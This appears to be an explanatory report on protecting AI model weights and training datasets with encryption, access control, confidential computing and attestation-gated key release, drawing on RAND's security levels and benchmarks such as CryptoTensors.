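# Adapting encryption and access control to AI model weights and very large training datasets

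## What has to be protected, and what do encryption and access control do?

Encryption turns data into a form that nobody can read without a secret key. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which people and programs may read, change or run something on a computer. Engineers developed both for files, databases and messages, and AI developers now also use them to protect model weights and training data. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were a Meta language model, leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model, leaked in January 2024.

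### Weights, checkpoints, corpora and the key-value cache

A large language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and the matching code can run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Developers of closed models rarely publish exact counts, so open models provide firmer figures. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the model of that name, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on April 23, 2026. It was then the largest model with downloadable weights, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals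 to raise prices and cap usage*.

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. 1.6 trillion weights take up 3.2 terabytes in a 16-bit format and 1.6 terabytes in an 8-bit format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token (a word or part of a word), but the servers normally keep all the weights loaded because the next token may use different ones.

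A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, made during or after training. One made late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that developers make many checkpoints because hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. A checkpoint from which training can resume also holds the state of the training algorithm. The widely used Adam algorithm stores two additional numbers for every weight, so the checkpoint can be several times larger than the weights alone.

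The training corpus is even larger. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, or roughly 24 trillion words. At four bytes per token, that is about 128 terabytes, not counting the raw source documents. Images, audio and video take up far more space, and Guo and Tomlinson describe storage systems that hold petabytes and even exabytes (thousands and millions of terabytes).

A running model also has a working memory, the key-value cache. As the model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of intermediate numbers for every token, the "keys" and "values", and keeps them so that it need not compute them again for each new token. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption keys.) The cache grows with the length of the text. In a common layout its size in bytes is

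2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

For a text of one million tokens, the key-value cache of a model with 60 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and a 16-bit format would take up about 246 gigabytes. Newer designs make the cache much smaller. *DeepSeek-V4*, an article by Hugging Face, which hosts DeepSeek's model for download, puts that model's cache at roughly 2% of the size of a comparable standard layout. Because the cache is derived from the user's text, it needs the same secrecy as the text.

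### How encryption works

Symmetric encryption uses one key both to encrypt and to decrypt. The usual method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles blocks of 16 bytes under a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Longer data needs a rule for applying AES to one block after another. In Galois/Counter Mode, or GCM, the computer applies AES to a counter and combines the result with the data:

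Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i)

Here Pᵢ is a block of the original data, Cᵢ is the encrypted block, K is the key, i is the counter, and N is the nonce, a number chosen anew for each encryption. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Applying ⊕ to Cᵢ and the same AES output restores Pᵢ.

The computer then calculates a tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the encrypted blocks and the key. The recipient calculates the tag again before accepting the data, and if anyone has altered even one bit, the two tags will almost certainly differ. AES-GCM therefore protects against tampering as well as reading, which matters for weights because a changed weight file can produce a model that behaves differently. If someone uses the same nonce twice under one key, an attacker can combine the two encrypted texts to cancel out the AES output, learn how the originals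 differ, and then forge tags.

Large systems use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts one piece of data, such as one file of a checkpoint. A master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data keys, and each wrapped data key can be stored next to the file it protects. The master key stays inside a key management service or a tamper-resistant hardware module, which unwraps data keys on request. When a company replaces its master key, it re-encrypts only the short data keys, not the terabytes of weights.

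### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest is stored on a disk or in a storage service, while data in transit is moving over a network or a link between chips. Encrypting weights in both states is ordinary practice, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalog of security controls, recommends it for every deployed model.

AES does not protect data while it is in use. To produce a token, the processor has to multiply and add the weights, but AES is designed to destroy every arithmetic relation between the numbers it encrypts, so multiplying two encrypted weights and decrypting the result gives noise. The server therefore decrypts the weights first and loads them into memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. In June 2025, they judged that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted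 numbers, was not yet ready for the scale and speed of AI models.

A server may run the same model for weeks, with the decrypted weights in its memory the whole time. The operating system can read them, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone who gains control of either. Disk encryption does not prevent this, because it protects against theft of the disk.

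### Access control

In an access control system, each person, program or machine has an account and proves its identity with, for example, a password, a hardware security key or a digital certificate. Administrators then attach permissions to roles and assign the roles to accounts. An engineer who maintains deployed models might have a role that allows restarting the servers but not downloading the weight files. A training program might be allowed to read one part of the corpus and write checkpoints to a single folder.

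The principle of least privilege is that a role should have only the permissions its work requires. Logs record who used which permission and when, so security staff can notice odd behavior and reconstruct a theft afterwards.

The key management service links encryption to access control. Anyone may copy an encrypted file, but only accounts for which the service unwraps the data key can read it. Software enforces these rules, but they may not stop a machine's administrator, who can usually change its software or read its memory directly.

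### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine running on it, that is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. The hardware blocks other software, including the operating system's kernel, from accessing the TEE's memory. It also disables the debugging tools that would otherwise let an administrator watch a program run. Most designs encrypt the memory as well. The processor still computes on decrypted numbers inside the TEE, so the arithmetic is unchanged, but fewer people and programs can access those numbers. Intel and AMD build TEE features into their server processors, and some recent GPUs have their own. Running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing.

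Attestation lets a remote party check what is running in a TEE. Suppose a server needs the data key for an encrypted weight file, and the key is controlled by a key broker, a service that releases keys only under stated conditions. When the server starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. When the server later requests the data key, the broker replies with a fresh random number. Software in the TEE then creates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting, and the hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and the public key. The broker checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software, and confirms that the report is new by checking for the random number it sent. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the public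 key, so that only the TEE, which holds the private key, can decrypt it.

The report identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A program on the approved list will pass every check even if it has a flaw that copies weights into a log file. The scheme also depends on keeping the hardware's signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can forge reports.

### Three parties with different secrets

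Running a model involves up to three parties. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model. The data owner supplies the prompts and receives the answers. The operator runs the machines and is often a cloud provider.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the data owner and the operator. The data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the model owner and the operator. The operator wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma" and add that operators must also defend their data centers against malicious code that a customer brings in.

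One organization can have two of these roles, which changes what needs to be hidden. An AI company that serves its model from its own data center is both model owner and operator, so it is concerned with outside attackers and its own staff. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers is both data owner and operator. Its patient records stay on site, but the model owner's weights are on a machine that the hospital controls. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to block its own direct access to the weights from the start of training.

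### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

The protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common vocabulary for this. It defines five levels of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker (OC) | Time and budget for one operation | Some measures that the matching SL adds |
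|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days; up to $1,000 | Least privilege, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks; up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, all keys in a key management system, encryption in transit |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months; up to $1 million | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people |
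| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year; up to $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years; up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates in the third row because defending against either takes a similar investment, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate and already has access. State operations in the top row, OC5, are rare by definition. Leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND is more guarded about its highest security level. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, or most of them, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

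These levels rest on expert judgment, mainly from interviews with 32 specialists, rather than on measured rates of break-ins. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard.

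Two years on, the scale is widely used, and its authors' institution has extended it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions unchanged and adds a parallel set of levels for research know-how, which can leak in a conversation. It gives the example of an organization that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Work has also begun on turning the levels into formal requirements. The agenda for a workshop on AI data centers (NIST, 2026) included talks on an SL5 specification and a "RAND SL3 Standard." But Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that the field still lacks established security standards of its own.

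In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. The most detailed attempt to bring it within reach is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It found that current AI chips still fall short of what SL5 requires. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about the narrower task of running a finished model. It presents a design for SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technology, but they would need fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on physical access. With these restrictions, the facilities would be suitable for national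 security or emergency response, but much less suitable for a public chatbot or for training.

It is disputed whether a private company can reach SL5 by itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that it cannot, because only governments have the counterintelligence and secure sites that SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues leave the question open with regard to staff, and have asked for evidence on whether private background checks can be thorough enough.

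## Why do standard measures fit model weights and training corpora badly?

AES, key management and access lists work on stored weights and training data much as they do on any other stored files. Problems arise from how developers use these files and what a thief can do with a copy.

### A running model reads its weights at memory speed

A database server decrypts the few records a query needs, returns them and discards the decrypted copies. Designers of encrypted storage could therefore assume that only a small part of the data would be decrypted at any moment, and that decryption would take much less time than the rest of the work. Neither assumption holds for a language model. A dense model uses all its weights to produce each token, so it has to fetch them all from memory every time.

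Take a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1 terabyte. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put the top speed of AES-GCM on one core of a server processor at about 13.9 gigabytes per second. To decrypt the model once, a single core needs

1,000 GB ÷ 13.9 GB/s ≈ 72 seconds.

That is tolerable for a server that loads the model and then runs it for weeks. The encrypted path into the GPU is somewhat slower, at about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading the whole model through one path would take about 100 seconds. But each GPU has its own path, so eight GPUs that each load an eighth of the model would need about 13 seconds.

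Now suppose the server kept the weights encrypted in memory and decrypted them each time it used them. NVIDIA gives the memory speed of its B200 GPU as about 8 terabytes per second, and text generation often runs close to the limit of memory speed. Keeping up with one GPU would take

8,000 GB/s ÷ 13.9 GB/s ≈ 575 cores.

Eight GPUs would need about 4,600 cores. The server that Yin and Wang (2026) tested in *The Serialized Bridge* had 172 cores for eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs.

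Models that use only some of their weights for each token have the same problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, which take up 49 gigabytes at one byte each, and one core would need 3.5 seconds to decrypt them. A busy server can reduce the work per user by using each weight it fetches for several users at once, but different users' tokens use different weights, so the server still reads much of the model at every step.

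These figures are for general-purpose processor cores. Some server processors have dedicated AES circuits beside the memory, which would be faster, but GPU memory is much more demanding. According to Yin and Wang, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks outside access to GPU memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid, however, describe the weights there as encrypted.

### One model occupies many chips and exists in many copies

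Access control is simplest when the secret sits on one machine with a clear boundary. A B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the one-terabyte model needs at least six of them. The GPUs exchange intermediate results while they work on each token, so the operator has to protect the links between them and check every chip. Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured systems lose only about 1 to 3% of their speed to this protection when they run a model. Checking the system is harder. Yin and Wang found that a cloud customer can verify the processor and GPUs of a B300 server, but not the software the operator uses to control the switches between the GPUs.

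Model weights exist in many copies, which contradicts a second common assumption, that there is one master copy to protect. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to secure a model: training, research, internal use, a public service, and machines that belong to another organization. Each has its own copies, in addition to the checkpoints. A company that runs a popular model on 1,000 servers has 1,000 decrypted copies in memory, and its key management service has to release the key to each server.

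RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a single forgotten copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. It therefore asks for all copies to be kept on a small number of monitored systems as early as SL2. Many other controls also depend on this.

### An inexact copy still works

Weights tolerate small errors much better than an encryption key, which is worthless with one wrong bit, or a program, which may crash with a few. Developers routinely round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization, and several of the models that Asad and Grunseid tested were in 4-bit formats. Our trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each but only 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. A thief who can send out 10 megabits per second unnoticed would need more than 18 days for the larger file and less than five for the smaller one.

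Rounding also defeats monitoring tools that recognize a sensitive file by its fingerprint, because the rounded file has a different fingerprint. A security team that limits outgoing data has to base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the stored file.

An attacker can make an approximate copy of a model without accessing the weight file. In distillation, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because customers have to receive readable answers. *AI Security Priorities* calls distillation an open problem even for hardware built specially to guard weights.

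Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect. RAND counts their large size as an advantage because it makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the weights as a file, so a company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

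### Nobody can revoke stolen weights

Much of ordinary security relies on disabling stolen credentials, which limits how long a thief can profit from a break-in. Administrators replace stolen passwords, banks cancel stolen cards, and certificate authorities revoke stolen certificates.

Stolen weights keep working on any suitable hardware. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that after a theft, the developer no longer controls the model and the thief can train away its safety measures. The thief also avoids nearly all the cost. In 2024, RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

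Deleting the copies afterwards is nearly impossible. When a developer has deliberately published a model's weights, websites can take the files down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep and share them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

A leak of model weights cannot be reversed, but the same is true of medical records. The commercial value of a stolen model probably falls quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the best downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, so a thief's advantage over people who download a free model may last less than a year. However, a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

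### A corpus mixes sources with different permissions

In an ordinary file system, each file has an owner and a list of accounts that may read or change it. A training corpus can contain public web pages, a licensed newspaper archive, computer code under dozens of licenses and a company's own customer records. RAND notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it than over their weights. A public web page doesn't need to be kept secret, but the company still has to know whether it may train on the page, for what purpose and for how long. A standard list of read and write permissions does not record these terms.

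The number of records is also a problem. A corpus of 24 trillion words, about the size of DeepSeek's, contains 24 billion documents if they average 1,000 words each. Giving each document its own 32-byte key would produce 768 gigabytes of keys, and a key management service that handled 10,000 requests per second would need four weeks to unwrap each key once. Grouping documents by source reduces the number of keys, but a document with unusual terms then gets the same treatment as the rest of its group.

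Preparing text for training makes permissions even harder to track. Software removes duplicates, converts the text to tokens, joins short documents into sequences of equal length and shuffles the sequences. Unless engineers have built the software to keep each document's license with its text, the link between them is lost. Duplicates can also have conflicting permissions, since the same article may appear on one site that allows training and on another that forbids it.

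The principle of least privilege also gives little protection here. It works well for a clerk who needs ten customer files out of a million, but a training program needs to read the whole corpus, so anyone who takes over its account can read everything.

### Training dissolves the boundaries between records

An administrator can normally withdraw access to one record and leave the others alone. This is no longer possible once a model has learned from the record, because of the way training changes the weights. In its simplest form, one training step is

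w_new = w − η × (1/B) × Σ ∇L(xᵢ, w).

w stands for all the weights, and x₁ to x_B are the B records in the current batch. L measures the model's error on a record, and ∇L is the rate at which that error changes with each weight. The training program averages ∇L over the batch and moves the weights a small distance, set by η, in the direction that reduces the error.

Each training step averages the effects of all the records in a batch into a single change for each weight. The next step starts from the changed weights, so the effect of every later record depends partly on the earlier ones. After many thousands of steps, a given record may have influenced nearly every weight, and no group of weights corresponds to that record alone. The developer therefore cannot isolate the record's contribution to encrypt or subtract it, yet the model may still repeat parts of the record to users who never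 had permission to read it.

### New methods or ordinary security?

Developers differ widely in how well they protect their weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some have committed to keeping out criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They also report that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights. The one or two cases RAND counted were leaks, which need not involve a break-in.

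Specialists disagree about how many new methods are needed. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by researchers from the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), RAND and other organizations, argues that methods borrowed from traditional software may not protect weights adequately. In its ranking of priorities, which was informed by more than 20 leaders and experts, confidential computing came 4th in importance and a secure weight module came 8th. The module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and return only the model's outputs.

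To rank the projects, the researchers first interviewed five specialists and listed about 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added their own ideas and scored the projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them for each project. Changing one score from 4 to 5 therefore raises an average of 14 scores by more than 6 points. Confidential computing averaged 42.7 and the secure weight module 35.5, so two people could have reversed their order by changing their scores. On the original scale, however, the participants agreed more closely about confidential computing than about most other projects.

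The agenda also ranks projects by cost-effectiveness, dividing each project's importance by the effort required, then by one plus the number of existing efforts. Of the 20 projects with published scores, a public collection of security guides and training materials ranked first, at 2.29, and confidential computing ranked last, at 0.02. The formula gives lower scores to work that others are already doing, so confidential computing may still be worth funding.

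Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the results. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the ranking. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure statement acknowledges that both companies could profit from the recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of influence. The companies could profit more directly from the recommendations about audits and agents than from the two hardware projects. The field is small, and RAND's 2024 report also had an author from Pattern Labs, so that report does not independently confirm the agenda.

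An earlier survey of a different group found similar results. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and 53 responded, each rating a few areas they knew well. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance (whether a solution would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress).

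| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

Access control had the widest gap between the two scores of any area in the survey, but with only four raters, this result is suggestive at most. A low tractability score does not mean a problem is unsolvable, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs of two to five years for this kind of security engineering.

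The opposing view is that most thieves would use ordinary weaknesses, so doing ordinary security well matters more than inventing new methods. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights gives this view some support. Only 5 are specific to AI, including distillation and tampering with machine-learning software before the developer installs it. The rest, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, badly configured systems, bribery and burglary, are familiar from other industries. One of RAND's examples is the break-in at the password company LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

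Counting routes does not show how often thieves would use each one, and RAND does not estimate this. Its security levels are better evidence for this view. RAND includes updates, strong authentication and control over copies in the first two levels, but introduces confidential computing only at SL4, the level for state-backed attackers. Casper and Mindermann likewise write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, although they mean incidents of all kinds, not only thefts. Their research priorities for weights and data include testing a model before its developer publishes it to see how much harm it could do, and filtering dangerous material out of training data.

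The two views overlap. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic security is essential and that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting weights. *AI Security Priorities* also advises building on existing security practice and developing new methods only where AI needs them. The two kinds of protection depend on each other. Confidential computing is meant to stop a thief with an administrator's password from reading a server's memory, but it will not help if the same password lets the thief add a malicious program to the list of approved software.

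The basics are therefore the better investment for a company worried mainly about criminals. A company that expects attacks by states also needs the new methods, some of which take years to build. RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on the slowest higher-level measures if they will need them within a few years.

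## How can a weight file be encrypted and its key released only to approved machines?

Encrypted weight files are practical because a server can decrypt the model once, at startup, which takes seconds or minutes. However, loading software needs to find and read individual parts of a file, and encryption can make this harder. The owner also needs a way to give the key only to approved servers.

### The Safetensors format

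Many developers publish language models in Safetensors, a format Hugging Face designed to replace Pickle, an older format whose files can run arbitrary code when opened. PyTorch's *Safetensors* notes that Hugging Face contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. A Safetensors file contains only numbers and their labels, which also makes it suitable for protected hardware. Attestation usually covers the software a machine loads at startup, and a Pickle file could later introduce unapproved code.

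A model's weights are divided into tables of numbers called tensors, often several hundred. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents how a safetensors file stores them. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which is readable text listing each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions in the data that follows. That data is the raw numbers, stored one tensor after another without gaps. For example, if the first tensor has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns of 16-bit numbers, it starts at position 0 and ends at position 2,097,152.

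A program can therefore read the short header and then load only the tensors it needs, which is called lazy loading. This is especially useful when each GPU holds a different part of the model. Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load BLOOM, an open model from 2022, onto eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

The layout also allows memory mapping, in which the operating system makes a file appear to a program as part of its memory. The system fetches each piece from disk only when the program first uses it. If the piece is already in memory, the program can read it there without making another copy.

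### Why not encrypt the whole file?

If the owner encrypts the entire file as one AES-GCM message, the loader can no longer read the header to find where each tensor begins. Memory mapping still works, but the mapped bytes are encrypted, so the decrypted weights need a second area of memory.

In principle, a program that knew a tensor's position in the file could decrypt that tensor alone, because GCM needs only the key, the nonce and the block's counter to decrypt a block. But the authentication tag covers the whole file, so the loader would have to process all of it before it could tell whether anyone had altered the tensor.

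AES-GCM also has a size limit. In its usual form, the block counter is 32 bits long, and two of its values are not available for data. With 16 bytes per block, the longest message is

(2³² − 2) × 16 bytes = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes ≈ 64 GiB, or 68.7 gigabytes.

Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, quotes this limit from the NIST standard to correct an internet standard whose limit was one byte too high. Past this limit, the counter repeats, which is as damaging as reusing a nonce. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, call the result a complete breakdown in security. They mention that a tool for encrypting genetic data already advises users to split larger files.

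A one-terabyte model would need at least 15 such messages. NIST is planning a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit block counter, which would remove this obstacle, but it had not drafted the text when it published its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in June.

Another option is to encrypt the disk and leave the file format alone. The usual method for disks, XTS, encrypts each sector of 512 to 4,096 bytes without changing its length. The operating system decrypts sectors as programs read them, so lazy loading and memory mapping work as before. But XTS has no authentication tag, so, as Mouha and Dworkin explain, the disk always returns some data, even if an attacker has changed what is stored. Once the disk is unlocked, any program with permission to read the file gets the decrypted weights.

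### How CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor separately

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of Safetensors that encrypts the tensors and leaves the header readable. To save a model, the owner chooses a master key, a pair of signing keys, the tensors to encrypt and a policy on who may load them. The software encrypts each of those tensors with its own random data key, using AES-GCM, for example, and then encrypts the data key with the master key.

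The software stores the nonces, tags and wrapped keys in the header, so each encrypted tensor is exactly as long as the original and all the positions in the header remain correct. It then signs the header. An ordinary Safetensors program can open the file but will read noise instead of the weights.

Loading the model takes four steps:

1. The loader reads the header, finds the public signing key and checks the signature.
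2. It checks the local part of the policy, which may require a particular device or an attestation report.
3. It fetches the master key from a local file or a key broker. A broker first checks the header's signature and the remote part of the policy.
4. When the program first uses a tensor, the loader unwraps that tensor's data key, decrypts the tensor and keeps the decrypted copy for later use.

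In practice, the design stays within GCM's 64 GiB size limit because a single tensor is far smaller than that. Using a fresh data key for every tensor also makes it very unlikely that two tensors will share the same key and nonce.

The readable header exposes the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture, and some owners want to hide that too. The signature is useful only if the loader has its own list of trusted signing keys. Otherwise a forger could replace the header, point it to a different key and sign it again. The local part of the policy is weak against a dishonest user, who controls the machine and can modify the loader to skip the check. The broker's part is stronger because it runs elsewhere, but Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and leave its integration to future work.

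Owners can also save time by encrypting only some of the tensors, though this may not be safe. The header contains no tag for an unencrypted tensor, so checking the header's signature does not detect changes to that tensor's values.

### What encryption adds to loading and saving

Zhu and colleagues tested six of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a hard disk. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results. Encryption barely increased file size, adding about 0.25 kilobytes per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for the 707 tensors of the largest model, which takes up about 61 GiB.

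To measure loading, they read every tensor and added up its numbers, which forced the computer to fetch all the data. They used two common Python libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Library | File | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Unencrypted | 41.4 s | 120 GiB |
| NumPy | Encrypted | 95.0 s | 182 GiB |
| PyTorch | Unencrypted | 1.6 s | 60 GiB |
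| PyTorch | Encrypted | 95.3 s | 181 GiB |

Encryption made loading 2.3 times slower with NumPy and about 60 times slower with PyTorch, although the encrypted file took the same time with both. The slowdowns differ because PyTorch mapped the unencrypted file and read the numbers in place, while NumPy made a copy. The memory figures fit this explanation, at roughly one copy of the model for PyTorch, two for NumPy and three for either library with encryption.

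The PyTorch baseline is also faster than a normal first start. It read 61 GiB in 1.6 seconds, or about 42 gigabytes per second, while a hard disk like the test server's typically delivers around 0.25 gigabytes per second. The file was almost certainly already in memory from an earlier run. Reading it from the disk would have taken more than four minutes, and the extra 94 seconds would have lengthened that wait by about a third.

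Most of the added time went into copying and converting data. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB with PyTorch took 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of that time, turning the result into a Python object took 41%, and decryption took 13.5%. If the same proportions hold for the whole 32-billion-parameter model, decryption accounts for about 13 of the 95 seconds, so better software could remove much of the delay.

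The current CryptoTensors library, which is based on the paper, partly addresses this. It can pass decrypted data to Python without the extra copy. Its second format version encrypts tensors in chunks of 2 MiB, so a loader could in principle decrypt several chunks at once, or only those that a particular GPU needs. The library can also rewrap the data keys under a new master key, but if the old master key has leaked, anyone who has it and an old copy of the file can still decrypt that copy.

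Zhu and colleagues also loaded the models into two programs for running them. Encryption increased the largest model's loading time from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face's Transformers, and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, which is built for serving many users. Once the model was running, encryption barely affected its speed. In vLLM, it generated 42.9 tokens per second with encryption and 43.1 without. The longer loading time matters mainly to a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises.

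Saving the largest model from PyTorch took 150 seconds instead of 77, again largely because of copying. The extra time could be a nuisance during training, when developers save checkpoints often, but the tests covered only finished models.

### Releasing the key to an approved machine

CryptoTensors lets an owner distribute the encrypted file freely, even on a public website, as long as the master key stays secret. Protecting the weights is harder when a customer wants to run the model on its own machines, because a customer who has the key can decrypt the file and copy the weights. Several companies therefore offer systems in which a key broker releases the key only to a protected environment running approved software.

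One example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026. The owner signs conditions for decryption, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the process.

Key release follows the usual pattern of attestation. The broker sends the machine a one-time challenge, the machine returns a signed report containing the challenge and a public key, and the broker uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key it sends back. The owner can also require a report from the GPU, and the broker checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates used to verify the signatures.

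Each part of the evidence blocks a different attack. Without the challenge, a customer could replay a report recorded before someone modified the software. Without the public key, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an approved machine and ask the broker to encrypt its response for a different machine. Without the GPU check, a protected processor might pass the decrypted weights to an unprotected GPU. Revocation lets the manufacturer withdraw its backing from a chip whose signing key has been stolen, but only after the manufacturer learns of the theft.

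OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public test suite, which has 91 tests in four levels, checks the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing all 91 tests shows that the software follows the protocol, but a customer's hardware needs a separate test. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in the same ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. OPAQUE acknowledges that the broker cannot recognize a forged report if the attacker has extracted a genuine signing key from a chip.

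### Which program is asking for the key?

Attestation can be too coarse for a large data center. Many operators use Kubernetes, which distributes programs across servers and restarts them when they fail. It runs them in small groups called pods, and one server may run many pods for different purposes. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why this caused problems for the company's own version of Kubernetes.

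In that system, the protected environment is the whole server. The hardware measures the software present when the server starts, but the pods start later, so two pods running different programs produce the same attestation. If the broker checked only this measurement, any pod could obtain a key meant for another. The broker also cannot rely on Kubernetes to identify the pods, because the design treats the central Kubernetes software as a possible attacker.

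Confidential AI had to give each workload its own identity. Attestation reports have a field for extra data, and putting the identity there can tie it to the hardware's signature. The broker releases the key only to the approved program running with the approved start-up options. Checking the options is sensible because a single option could, for instance, make an otherwise trustworthy program write its memory to a file.

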